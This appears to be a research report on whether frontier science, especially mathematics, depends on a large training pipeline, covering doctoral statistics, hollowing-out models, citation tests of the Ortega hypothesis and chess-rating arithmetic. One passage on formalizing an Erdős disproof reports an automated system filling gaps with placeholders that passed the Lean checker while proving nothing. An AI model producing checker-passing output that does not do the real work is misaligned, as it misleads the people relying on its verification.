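# Why frontier research depends on training many people, and what happens when the training pipeline shrinks

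## What the claim says and how a research pipeline works

A research field usually has a small group, the frontier community, that sets its direction and solves its hardest problems. A much larger number of people with similar training teach, referee, apply known methods, prove smaller results or work in industry. This report uses "practitioner" for anyone in either group who has the training to do or judge work in the field. People enter both groups through a pipeline, a sequence of training stages from school to a permanent research post, and some leave at every stage. Governments, universities and donors pay for the whole pipeline, so they have reason to ask whether the frontier community needs the other practitioners.

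The claim that frontier research depends on training many people has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, a field needs some minimum number of practitioners, below which its frontier community cannot replace itself or cannot get its results read, and the hard problems stay unsolved. In the weak form, there is no such minimum, but a smaller base slows frontier research or narrows it to fewer subjects. A single field that lost its base and kept producing first-rate work for longer than one career would refute the strong form as a general law. The weak form is harder to refute, but it would hold even if halving the base slowed frontier research by only 1%, so a ministry deciding how many doctoral places to fund needs to know the size of the effect.

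*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) argues that mathematical capacity is a community of people changed by years of training, and that no country can "conjure a mathematical workforce on demand". Park expects capacity to become "thinner, more uneven, and far harder to rebuild" if training breaks down, which is the weak form of the claim. Park also makes the strong claim that once the people with the judgment have gone, nobody can read the books they leave behind. The essay is advocacy aimed at Washington, and it supports the strong claim with an analogy (nobody would attempt heart surgery after only watching videos) rather than data.

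### The stages in American mathematics

The pipeline starts in school. Some pupils join mathematical circles, where a mathematician or a keen teacher works through hard problems with a small group. Others enter competitions, and a country's top six competitors go on to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither activity is required for the later stages of the pipeline. Federal degree statistics begin only at university.

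The US awarded about 50,600 degrees in mathematics and statistics in 2022, most commonly bachelor's degrees, according to Data USA's *Math & Statistics*, a page that repackages public data. Fewer people go on to graduate school. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, counted 19,948 master's students and 14,031 doctoral students in the subject in 2024 (*Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*, 2026). That year 2,004 people completed a doctorate: 921 in mathematics proper, 442 in applied mathematics and 641 in statistics. New PhDs in mathematics proper had a median age of 29 and finished a median of 6.7 years after their bachelor's degree, according to NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles*.

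After the PhD, the usual next step towards research is a postdoc, a temporary job meant mainly for further research training. US institutions had 1,238 postdocs in mathematics and statistics in 2024, up from 991 in 2017, according to NCSES's *Distribution of postdoctoral appointees across science, engineering, and health fields*. Then comes the tenure track, the American route to a permanent post. In the last hiring round before the pandemic, departments made 735 tenure-track hires, according to the American Mathematical Society survey reported in *Academic Recruitment, Hiring, and Attrition during 2018–2019* (Jahan, Barr and colleagues, 2022). Only 209 of those hired were new PhDs, while 236 had been postdocs the year before and 123 had held other temporary teaching or research jobs. In research departments, meaning doctoral mathematics departments, only 23 of the 245 tenure-track hires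 came straight from a doctorate.

For comparison, US universities awarded 2,010 doctorates in the subject in 2019, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and sex*. The gap is old and has grown. *Temporal dynamics of faculty hiring in mathematics*, an analysis of more than 120,000 records from 150 institutions over seven decades, found that even graduates of the departments with the best placement records had become less likely to get a post in a doctorate-granting department.

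Many people leave before finishing a doctorate. *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues, 2026) uses published completion and attrition studies to set yearly rates for each stage. In the model, 17% of graduate students finish each year and 8% leave without finishing, so about one in three never finish. Among postdocs, 25% leave academia each year and at most 18% move to a faculty job, so more than half never get one. An older and much smaller source, *Results from a 2016 Pilot Survey on Math Post-docs* (2017), is consistent with this. It reports that 41 people, a quarter of the group, moved on to tenure-track posts in doctoral departments.

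Those who leave after the PhD mostly go to companies. Of the 1,833 new doctorates in 2024 who reported their plans, 33.5% had a postdoc, 38.3% had another job and 26.4% were still looking for work or further study, according to NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*. Industry and business took 47.6% of those with other jobs and universities 40.7%, and fewer than half of the university jobs were on the tenure track. Together, these figures imply that about 7% of these graduates went straight to a tenure-track post. The academic share of non-postdoc jobs in the United States fell from 73% in 2004 to 39% in 2024, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. People who take a job in finance or software remain practitioners, but they no longer supervise students and seldom referee papers.

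### Six ways the top could depend on the base

Frontier research may depend on many people for their ideas. Leading papers may build on many modest ones, a claim that sociologists of science call the Ortega hypothesis and that citation records can test. Research may also depend on junior researchers' labour. They work out examples, write code, run experiments in the laboratory sciences and teach introductory courses that senior staff would otherwise have to teach. They accept low pay because they are learning the trade, an exchange known as the apprenticeship bargain.

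The base also supplies recruits. Everyone now at the frontier will retire, and if nobody can tell which eighteen-year-olds will become exceptional, a field has to train many people to find a few. The base supplies teachers too. Much research skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly learn by working beside someone who has it, so a field needs enough people who can pass it on.

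The pipeline also includes readers and checkers. Park's example is the planar unit distance problem, which is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured an upper bound in 1946, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The same day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and put it into a form other people could use. This second task is called proof digestion, the work between checking a proof and a community understanding it.

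Computers can do part of the checking. Formalization means rewriting a proof in a language, such as Lean, that a computer can check. The program confirms that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. It cannot confirm that the definitions match what the mathematician had in mind, or that an assumption written into the statement is true. Park describes two attempts to formalize the Erdős disproof. In the first, Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory, and the automated system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. In the second, a team completed a formalization by assuming the two deepest results without proof. In both cases, it took someone who knew the subject to see what the checker had let through. Both attempts date from the two months after the disproof, so they reflect the tools of mid-2026 and don't establish a lasting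 limit.

Finally, frontier research depends on political and financial support. In American mathematics, more doctoral students rely mainly on teaching assistantships than on any other source of funding, so undergraduates who will never do research help pay for doctoral training. Former students also vote, sit on budget committees and run companies that hire mathematicians.

These six kinds of dependence involve different people in different numbers. A few dozen specialists may be enough to read a hard proof, while the case for public funding may need thousands of people who once enjoyed a mathematics course. A fall in student numbers could therefore do serious harm through one kind of dependence and none through another, so evidence about one kind is weak evidence about the others.

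### Why a wide base beside a strong top proves little

Countries with many trained mathematicians tend to have celebrated ones too, but the American record shows why this doesn't prove that one leads to the other. Between 1949–50 and 1969–70, bachelor's degrees in mathematics rose from 6,382 to 27,442 a year and doctorates from 160 to 1,236, according to the federal table *Earned degrees in mathematics conferred by institutions of higher education*. American mathematics was also very strong in those decades. But federal research money grew enormously after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and it paid for both students and leading researchers. Mathematicians who had fled Europe in the 1930s and 1940s were by then teaching in American departments, and a large generation was reaching university age. Any of these could have increased the number of trained mathematicians, the strength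 of leading research, or both, without one causing the other.

Causation can also run from the top to the base. A department that solves a famous problem attracts applicants and grants, which widen the base. A larger population will also contain more exceptional people, even if they learn nothing from the others.

Comparing countries in a single year gives especially weak evidence, because a field can cut its intake and still look strong for a long time. Natural experiments give better evidence. These are outside events, such as a sudden death in a research group or a wave of emigration, that change one factor for some people and not for others, so researchers can measure its effect.

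### Hollowing out, worked through

Hollowing out means that fewer people are in the entry and middle stages of the pipeline while the senior ranks still look full. It happens because the researchers active at any moment are a stock, built up from the flow of people who enter each year. In a steady state, the stock equals the number of people who enter each year multiplied by the length of a career. If 100 people enter each year and each works for 35 years, the field has 3,500 researchers.

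If entry then drops to 50 a year and stays there, 100 people from the old, large cohorts still retire each year. The field shrinks by 50 people a year from 3,500, so after *t* years the fraction of its original size that remains is 1 − *t*/70, until *t* reaches 35 and the last large cohort has retired.

| Years after entry halves | All researchers | First 10 years of career | Middle 15 years | Last 10 years |
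|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 86% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 71% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 25 | 64% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 35 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

After ten years, the field still has 86% of its people and all its senior posts are filled, but it has only half as many young researchers. The most experienced group, which is likely to hold most of the prizes and editorships, does not shrink for 25 years, so anyone who judged the field by its famous researchers would not notice the decline until then.

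The 35-year career is a reasonable simplification. It implies that about 2.9% of researchers leave each year. Babasola and colleagues use 3% for faculty, and Jahan and colleagues found that 3.5% of tenured staff in mathematics departments retired in 2018–19. If 3% leave every year regardless of age and the number entering halves, the number of researchers falls to 87% of its original level after ten years, almost the same as with a fixed 35-year career, and to 67% after 35 years. The way retirement is modeled therefore has little effect on the early decline but changes how far the number eventually falls.

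A more serious objection concerns what "entry" means. In the model of Babasola and colleagues, the number of faculty hires each year is the number of vacancies or the number of candidates, whichever is smaller. Candidates currently outnumber vacancies, so when universities produce more PhDs, the surplus accumulates in postdoctoral posts and the faculty hardly grows. If universities had awarded 1,000 doctorates in 2019 instead of 2,010, departments could in principle have filled the same tenure-track posts from a shorter list, and the loss would have fallen first on postdoctoral posts and on employers outside universities. Halving doctoral places (Harvard has cut its doctoral intake by more than half, Park reports) therefore does not immediately halve entry to research, whereas a freeze on permanent posts reduces entry from the first year. So the 86% figure applies to cuts in hiring, or to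 cuts in training deep enough to exhaust the surplus. It is uncertain how many vacancies the surplus could fill, since many of those PhDs want to work in industry and many others specialize in something the vacancy does not call for.

The stock of researchers recovers more slowly than it shrinks. Suppose entry returns to 100 people a year after ten years at 50. The stock stops falling but stays at 86% of its original size for the next 25 years, because arrivals only match retirements until the ten small cohorts begin to retire. It returns to full size in year 45, when the last of those cohorts has retired. To make up the shortfall within a decade, the field would have to take in 150 people a year, three times its reduced rate.

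Even that assumes that trained people are available. If the surplus has gone, new researchers must be trained, which takes about ten years. At the median pace, someone who finishes a bachelor's degree in the year the money returns will complete a PhD in mathematics almost seven years later, then spend three years as a postdoc. A decision in year 10 to restore entry therefore takes effect in year 20, when the stock has fallen to 71%, and full recovery comes in year 55. New researchers also need existing ones to train them. If entry stays halved, by year 35 the field has half its former supervisors, and each would have to take on twice as many students to bring entry back to its old rate.

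## Whether leading scientists build on the work of ordinary ones

A small minority of scientists write a large share of the literature. In 1926 Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, proposed that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, Lotka's law predicts 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. About 61% of all authors in a field would have only one paper.

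Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, made a bolder claim in the 1960s. Under his square-root law, half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors, so 100 out of 10,000 authors would write half the papers. This follows from Lotka's law if there is no limit on how many papers one author can write. The author ranked *r* by output would then have about 6,100/*r* papers, so the combined output of the top authors grows with the logarithm of their number, and the logarithm of √*N* is half the logarithm of *N*. But the top-ranked author would have to write about 6,100 papers. If nobody writes more than 100, the 100 most productive authors write only 19% of the papers under the same 1/*n*² curve, and it takes about 750 authors to reach half.

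Lotka's law fits real data moderately well, and Price's fits badly. The exponent in Lotka's law varies by discipline, according to a review on the research blog Nintil. With an exponent of 3, there would be one author with ten papers for every 1,000 with one. The same review cites a count of 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Price's law implies that about 3,900 of them wrote half the papers. Yet the 150,000 who published in every year of that period, who must include nearly all the most prolific, had their names on only about 40% of the papers. Their names were also on 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations, so highly cited papers are much more concentrated among a few scientists than papers overall.

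Many of the other 99% may have co-authored those papers, so neither figure shows that they are dispensable. Output may also be more unequal than ability. In *High research productivity in vertically undifferentiated higher education systems*, Kwiek (2018) studies the most productive tenth of Polish academics and argues that small differences in talent turn into large differences in success, because rewards follow performance. To learn whether the leaders depend on everyone else, sociologists looked at whose work the leading papers cite.

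### The Ortega hypothesis and its first test

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that experimental science had advanced largely through "the work of men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". He thought scientific methods had become so reliable that people could apply them mechanically in one narrow area of physics or biology and get plenty of results without understanding the foundations.

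José Ortega y Gasset was complaining when he wrote that science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre men. *Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (Hoerman and Nowicke, 1995) argues that he counted all modern scientists among the mediocre because they were specialists, and never said that an elite of scientists rested on a base of lesser ones. The sociologist Jonathan Cole gave the passage that meaning, quoting it without the sentences about mechanical work, and coined the term "Ortega hypothesis" in 1970. The opposing Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that leading scientists build mainly on the work of earlier leading scientists.

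Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the claim on American physics in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They took the most cited paper of each of 84 university physicists and checked the standing of the people those papers cited. According to Nintil, which quotes the study at length, about 60% of the references went to physicists in nine top departments, who made up 21% of the profession, and 70% went to physicists with at least one honorific award, who made up 26%. A physicist in a top department therefore received, on average, five to six times as many of these references as one elsewhere. The Coles found that the references in less cited papers favoured eminent physicists in a similar way.

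The Coles concluded, tentatively, that physics might advance just as fast with fewer physicists. In Nintil's reading, this meant about half as many new PhDs each year. The Coles conceded that 15–20% of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite, but argued that many other people could have done it. They wrote that it would be hard to replace Murray Gell-Mann and much easier to replace someone he cites once. They also argued that the elite didn't need the rest of the profession as teachers, since 80% of American Nobel laureates had doctorates from nine universities. But they worried that a shrinking profession would discourage some brilliant recruits.

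The argument about replaceable scientists leaves out the difficulty of knowing in advance whose work the leaders will use. Suppose three leaders cite the work of 30 out of 100 other scientists. Cutting the 70 they never cite would not harm their research, but a ministry would have to know which 70 those were. If it cut 70 at random, the leaders would on average lose 21 of the 30 whose work they use, and the remaining scientists would have to make up the work.

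Commentary on the paper was less cautious than the paper itself. Dixon (1972), in *Shoddy research*, a column in *The Spectator*, claimed that most papers have no influence. Dixon relied on the Coles' finding that 80% of the articles in one year's *Physical Review* were cited four times or fewer in 1966, and 47% were cited once or not at all. But because those counts covered a single year, a paper cited three times every year for a decade would have fallen in the 80%. Over longer periods, most papers are cited at least once. Discover reports that fewer than 10% of recent papers in the Web of Science index remain uncited, compared with 20% of those from 1980.

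Stephen Cole later withdrew his conclusion about the number of scientists. In *Little science, big science revisited*, Cole and Meyer (1985) studied the boom and bust in American physics hiring between 1963 and 1975. They counted the new assistant professors in PhD-granting departments each year and checked whether anyone cited their work within three years of appointment. If departments had hired weaker candidates during the boom, the proportion cited should have dropped. It stayed roughly constant, so the number of physicists able to contribute rose and fell with the number hired.

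One citation is a very low standard, though. Nintil reports that among those hired between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations in any of the periods studied over 11 years, and only 25% received five or more in at least one period. The result is evidence against the idea that extra hires are useless, but it can't show that doubling the intake doubles the number of exceptional physicists.

### Larger tests

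Studies in other fields had much the same result as the Coles' original test, according to *A Contribution to the Dispute on the Ortega Hypothesis* (Kretschmer and Müller, 1990). Green found the pattern in criminology. In American sociology, Oromaner (1985) found that five highly influential articles cited few scholars who were average by lifetime citations, but warned that such a sample can't show what ordinary articles use. Snizek found a weaker pattern among Dutch physicists and thought it too weak to reject the Ortega hypothesis completely.

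Kretschmer and Müller also offered a different explanation for the pattern. In three of the four journals they examined, authors tended to cite people who had published about as much as they had. If scientists mostly cite others of their own rank because those are the people they know, leading scientists will cite one another even when the work of lesser-known people would have served just as well.

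The largest direct test came from Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*. They took the papers published in 6,578 journals in 2003 and the papers from 1996 onwards that these cited, then sorted both sets into percentile classes by citations in the five years after publication. As they framed it, the Ortega hypothesis predicts that highly cited and moderately cited papers draw equally on moderately cited work, while the Newton hypothesis predicts that highly cited papers draw more often on work in the top 1%.

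| Field | Papers from 2003 | References analysed | Share of references to top-1% papers | References found in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 248,812 | 3,809,845 | over 20% | 43% |
| Health sciences | 210,758 | 2,373,799 | over 20% | 31% |
| Physical sciences | 366,974 | 3,317,683 | under 20% | 31% |
| Social sciences | 41,095 | 278,146 | under 10% | 3% |

The results supported the Newton hypothesis in all four fields. The more citations a paper received, the more of its references went to the top 1%. The gap between more-cited and less-cited papers was large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences and smallest in the social sciences, where the database lacked almost everything that authors cited. Mathematics was one of ten subjects in the physical sciences group and has no separate result.

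Bornmann and colleagues suspected that authors might simply cite whatever was already famous, so they repeated the analysis using only references from 2002, whose eventual citation counts nobody writing a 2003 paper could have known. The results barely changed. That is good evidence against authors choosing papers for their high citation counts, but they would still have known which laboratory a paper came from. Influence could also run backwards, because readers of a successful 2003 paper find the papers it cites and raise their citation counts within the five-year window.

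More fundamentally, this test only compares how often top and weak papers cite top papers, so it can't show that top papers need nothing else. In the life sciences, where the tilt is strongest, Nintil estimates from the graph that a little over half of a top paper's references go to the top 1%, which leaves a large minority for other work. Bornmann and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether the leading papers could have been written using only top-level work. They nonetheless suggest concentrating funds on researchers with a record of high-impact papers, especially in the life and health sciences. Their data support that suggestion only if the moderately cited work would have appeared anyway.

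More recent work complicates the Newton hypothesis in a way that matters for funding. *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (Liu, Kunal and colleagues, 2023) analysed over 30 million papers from 1970 to 2014, including a large set in mathematics. Measured 30 years after publication, successful papers had indeed built on work that was also successful. But when a successful paper appeared, the work it built on typically had few citations. Among papers whose references ended up equally famous, the most successful had used those references before they became famous.

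Liu and colleagues summarise this in a quantity they call capacity, written φ:

φ = 1 − (average citations of the references when the paper appears) / (average citations of the references in the long run)

If a paper's references average 4 citations when it appears and eventually average 100, φ is 0.96. About 15% of papers with φ above 0.9 reached the top 5% by citations, compared with about 4% of papers with φ below 0.6. Nobel Prize-winning papers also had unusually high φ. One example is John Goodenough's 1955 theory of magnetism in certain oxides, which had fewer than 15 citations when experimenters took it up in the 1990s.

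Little-cited work doesn't always come from ordinary scientists. Goodenough, for example, later won a Nobel Prize. Part of the effect may also reflect the advantage of arriving early in a growing subject. Even so, a funder in 1990 who kept only the well-cited lines of research might have dropped work that the next breakthrough needed. Even if the Newton hypothesis is true in hindsight, it can be a poor guide to which scientists to stop funding.

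### What reference lists leave out

All of these tests treat references as a record of influence. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts checked this by reading papers and tracing what had shaped them. They reported in *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986) that very little of the influence appeared in the bibliographies; Kretschmer and Müller give the MacRobertses' figure as about 15%. In 1987 the MacRobertses used this finding to argue against the Coles. An author who builds on ten modest papers, they argued, may cite only the well-known paper that brought them together. Later authors will do the same, so the well-known paper gets the credit for work in the ten papers that are no longer cited.

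Nintil doubts that this is enough to support the Ortega hypothesis, because scientists also stop citing famous work once everyone knows it. Few people who use PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, cite the paper behind it, so a complete citation record might be even more unequal than the current one. The critique succeeds only if the missing influences were important, were more widely spread than the recorded ones, and came from people who were hard to replace. The MacRobertses showed that many influences go uncited, but they did not show whose work was missing.

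Authors also sometimes cite work they never read. Hoerman and Nowicke found an example in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis. Jonathan Cole's quotation from Ortega contained three small errors. Seven later articles that cited Ortega repeated the quotation, and six of them repeated all three errors, which suggests that most of the writers copied it from other papers.

Copying of this kind can make papers famous by luck. *Copied citations create renowned papers?* presents a model in which each new author picks three papers at random, cites them, and copies each of their references with probability one in four. Papers with a few early citations are copied more often and so gain even more citations. The model comes close to the real distribution of citations, including the handful of papers with 500 or more, even though every paper in it is equally good.

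A model based on luck can fit the distribution of citations even if luck isn't the cause, and other evidence suggests that high counts usually reflect more than luck. Nintil notes that physicists who went on to win the Nobel Prize between 1961 and 1965 averaged 62 citations in the 1961 index, while other cited scientists averaged 5.5. Social Science Space (2022) describes research in which the most cited papers were also the most likely to have strongly influenced the people citing them, though that likelihood rose sharply only at the very top. Citation counts are therefore reasonably good at identifying a field's most important papers but much worse at ranking the rest, which a test of the Ortega hypothesis would require.

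Some contributions never become citations. A referee who finds a gap in a proof improves the published paper, but the journal keeps the referee's name secret. A mathematician may spend two years on a method that fails, then save a colleague the same two years by explaining why in conversation. Someone at a seminar may suggest the lemma that makes an argument work and get a line in the acknowledgements, or no credit. Teaching is recorded even less often, though it may be how most research skill is passed on. The Coles' figure on Nobel laureates and their nine universities does not show who taught those laureates before graduate school.

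### Whether students and postdocs explain the lead of top departments

Leading scientists may also depend on other people's labour. Citation tests don't detect this because they treat a paper as the joint work of its authors, and a student co-author may have done much of the work on a professor's most cited paper.

In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) examined 78,802 American faculty members in 25 disciplines between 2008 and 2017. They counted non-faculty co-authors at the same address as group members, and split each professor's papers into those written with group members and those written without. They also separated the 12 disciplines in which professors normally lead a group and publish with it from the 13 in which they don't.

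Professors in the group-based disciplines published 1.92 papers a year, compared with 1.05 in the others. Without their group members, the figures were 0.74 and 0.78. Within the group-based disciplines, the most prestigious tenth of departments had on average 4.2 times as many funded students and postdocs per professor as the least prestigious tenth. Students and postdocs in prestigious departments were hardly more productive than those elsewhere, so the main difference was their number.

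To get better evidence of cause and effect, Zhang and colleagues followed 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career. Three to four years after the move, those who had joined departments with more funded junior researchers had, on average, 0.9 more people in their groups than similar professors who had joined departments with fewer.

There is good evidence that available labour makes groups bigger and that bigger groups publish more, but the evidence that labour explains the whole lead of top departments is weaker. Each step up a ten-step prestige scale was associated with 0.06 more papers a year written with the group and 0.04 more written without it, so about two-fifths of the difference lay outside the groups. In a separate comparison, professors who moved up in prestige published about half a paper more with their groups three years later than those who moved down, and about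 half a paper more without them. Extra group members can't easily explain the difference in papers written without the group.

The study also counts papers but does not measure their quality. Highly cited work does seem to be linked to where people are employed. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found that foreign-trained professors in the United States wrote more papers in the top 1% by citations than other professors. The difference almost vanished among people of the same rank and field at the same university in the same year. That is consistent with a labour advantage, but also with better equipment and colleagues, or with a university's skill at hiring.

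Individual drive is the main competing explanation. *The European research elite* (2025), a study of highly productive academics in 11 countries, found that institutional factors mattered little for who became a top performer. It favours the old "sacred spark" theory that some people are more driven to do research. The study focused on attitudes and behaviour, so it is a weak test of whether an extra postdoc would help.

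Baten (2025) found that teams with more first-time authors tended to produce more disruptive papers, meaning papers that later authors cite without also citing the older work behind them. The association held across disciplines and team sizes. This may be because newcomers bring fresh ideas, or because unusual projects attract newcomers.

Zhang and colleagues class mathematics among the disciplines without a group norm, although their finer breakdown shows that statistics has one. In disciplines without the norm, having more funded students and postdocs did not predict more papers per professor. A physicist or biologist who lost half of a research group would probably publish much less, but the study gives no reason to expect the same of a mathematician.

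But the method only detects help that leads to co-authorship. Mathematics students often publish their thesis results alone, so that work counts towards their own records. The method also misses the help of a student who works out examples for a supervisor and is only thanked in the acknowledgements. Students who teach introductory courses could give their professors more time for research, but earlier research Zhang and colleagues cite found no significant link between teaching loads and output. If that holds in mathematics, the teaching that doctoral students do matters more as a way to pay them than as a way to free their professors.

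### Which kinds of dependence survive

The citation tests are strong evidence against the version of the claim in which leading papers draw evenly on the published literature. A large part of that literature could probably disappear without depriving leading papers of an idea they use. At least when combined with the findings on research groups, the tests also weaken the argument that mathematics needs a wide base for its labour, though that argument remains strong in laboratory science. They reveal little about the need for recruits, teachers, readers and public support, because none of these leaves much trace in a reference list.

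Even if the Newton hypothesis were entirely correct, it would not follow that a field could manage with a few dozen people. The Coles' nine top departments had a fifth of American physicists, and Nintil, which accepts the hypothesis, estimates the elite at 1–5% of working scientists, or possibly 10%. Somebody also has to choose those people before they have done their best work.

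## How the size of the pool affects who reaches the top

The selection argument for a wide base is that a field has to train many people because it can't spot the exceptional ones early. By this argument, a smaller pool will contain fewer exceptional people and its best member will be weaker, though these two effects differ greatly in size.

### What halving the pool does

Suppose people's eventual research ability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes height. The usual unit is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about 1 in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above it. Suppose also that a field trains *n* people drawn at random, and let *M* be the ability of the best one.

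A short argument puts a ceiling on the expected value of *M*, written E[*M*]. For any positive number *t*, the quantity e^(*tM*) is one of the *n* values of e^(*tX*), where *X* is one person's ability, so it can't exceed their sum. For a normal distribution each of those values averages e^(*t*²/2), so E[e^(*tM*)] is at most *n*·e^(*t*²/2). The exponential curve bends upwards, which means that e^(*t*E[*M*]) can't exceed E[e^(*tM*)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

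E[*M*] ≤ (ln *n*)/*t* + *t*/2

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2 ln *n*), so

E[*M*] ≤ √(2 ln *n*)

The true expected value lies somewhat below this ceiling.

| People trained | Ceiling, √(2 ln *n*) | Expected ability of the best | Expected number above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 13.5 |
| 5,000 | 4.13 | 3.68 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 1.3 |

Halving the pool from 10,000 people to 5,000 lowers the expected ability of the best person by only 0.17 standard deviations, or about two and a half points on an IQ scale. But the number of people above any fixed level is proportional to the size of the pool, so it halves. If the frontier community consists of the people more than three standard deviations above the mean, it loses half its members, even though its best member is almost as able as before.

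Removing half the pool at random has an even chance of removing the best person, but the expected maximum falls only a little because somebody nearly as good usually remains. Which country produces the best mathematician also depends heavily on luck. If one country trains 10,000 people and another trains 5,000 with the same spread of ability, the smaller country still has a one in three chance of producing the best, since each of the 15,000 is equally likely to be that person. One famous mathematician is therefore very weak evidence of how many people a country trained.

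A small difference in ability could still make a large difference to results. Suppose, as an invented example, that each extra standard deviation of ability multiplied the value of someone's work by ten. A drop of 0.17 standard deviations in the best person's ability would then reduce the value of their work by about a third.

The average and the spread of ability matter too. As Hjort (2026) explains in *Anyone for chess?*, the expected best is roughly the average plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln *n*). By that formula, 10,000 people with a standard deviation of 16 have the same expected best as about 36,000 people with the same average and a standard deviation of 15. Hjort says only 15% more people would be needed, but he made a mistake in solving the equation. Training that helps the ablest students go further might therefore raise the single best result more than a much larger intake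 would.

### A test on chess players

Chess can test this arithmetic because tournament players have numerical ratings. In *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009), Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues used the German rating list, which had 113,386 men and 7,013 women. They paired the top 100 men with the top 100 women by rank and estimated how far apart the pairs would be if both groups were random draws from the same distribution. The men led by 353 points on average, and the difference in group size alone predicted a lead of 341. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the difference in participation accounted for 96% of the gap.

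That figure depends on a normal curve and an approximation. According to the blog post *Analyzing Gender Gap in Chess* (2023), the formula used puts the best of *n* players 1.25 + 0.287 ln *n* standard deviations above the average. For the two German groups, this makes the expected gap between the best man and the best woman 0.80 standard deviations. An exact calculation for normal draws gives about 0.65, so the approximation exaggerates the effect of group size at the very top.

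In 2010, the epidemiologist Michael Knapp criticized the original study's use of a normal curve. The model predicted a rating of 3010 for the strongest German, when no German was above 2700, according to *Scientific Explanations of the Performance Gender Gap in Chess* (Brancaccio and Gobet, 2023). (Gobet also co-wrote the original study.) Knapp used ranks instead. If sex made no difference to skill, women would be scattered at random through the combined list. With the German numbers, the best woman would be about 17th on average, and the second-best about 34th. Knapp compared these expected places with the real ones and found that participation explained about 67% of the gap.

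David Smerdon, an economist and chess grandmaster, replied in *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2* that ranks discard information. When he wrote, Magnus Carlsen was rated 70 points above the second-ranked player, who was one point above the third, yet a ranking treats the two steps as equal. The objection has limited force because the method still expresses the expected gap in rating points. *A Spatial Analysis of Sex Differences in Chess Expertise Across 24 Countries* (Blanch and Comas, 2023) applied the same approach to 112,258 players. Participation explained 73% of the gap on average, with national figures ranging from 53% in Russia to 88% in Slovakia.

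Pool size therefore seems to explain most of the gap between the top hundreds, though less than Bilalić and colleagues claimed. Researchers disagree about the rest, partly because rating lists include only people who started playing and kept at it. Zaragatski (2014), in *Men, women and chess skill*, notes that if ability affects who gives up, the number of players is partly a result of the skill gap it is supposed to explain. Brancaccio and Gobet report that one American study looked for a difference in drop-out between matched boys and girls and found none.

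The size of the pool may also affect how well people play. *Study Reveals New Insights Into Gender Gap In Chess*, a Chess.com article on newer American research, reports that girls started with ratings closer to boys' in areas where they made up a larger share of new players. If having more peers helps people learn, or if welcoming clubs attract stronger beginners, a larger pool would tend to have players who are stronger on average, as well as more of them.

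Predictions about the single best person remain unreliable even with a curve chosen for the purpose. Hjort fitted one to the 14,671 active men rated 2100 or higher in January 2026 and found that it matched the list closely. But the curve implies about a dozen men at 2840 or above, and only Carlsen had reached that rating. Halving the pool at random halves the number of people above a given level, whatever the shape of the curve.

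### Whether a good early filter would do instead

Universities don't admit students at random, so a ministry could try to make up for training fewer people by choosing them more carefully. How well this works depends on how accurately early signals predict later ability and on how large the cut is.

Suppose 10,000 eighteen-year-olds take a test, and the field trains only the top scorers. As before, 13.5 of the 10,000 would end up more than three standard deviations above average if trained. The table shows how many of these 13.5 get a place. A correlation of 0 means the test is no better than a lottery, and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

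| Correlation of test with later ability | Top 5,000 trained | Top 1,000 trained | Top 100 trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 9.2 |

The objection is right about moderate cuts. With a correlation of 0.5, the field loses less than half an exceptional person on average when the intake is halved, because almost everyone who will be outstanding is already in the top half. But if the intake is cut to a tenth, the field loses a third of its future frontier community at a correlation of 0.5, and more than 60% at 0.3.

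Some recent evidence suggests that early performance is a poor guide to who will reach the top. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a review of studies of top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, found that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. Among the very best adults, those with the highest peaks tended to have done less well when young, according to a passage quoted in The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers*.

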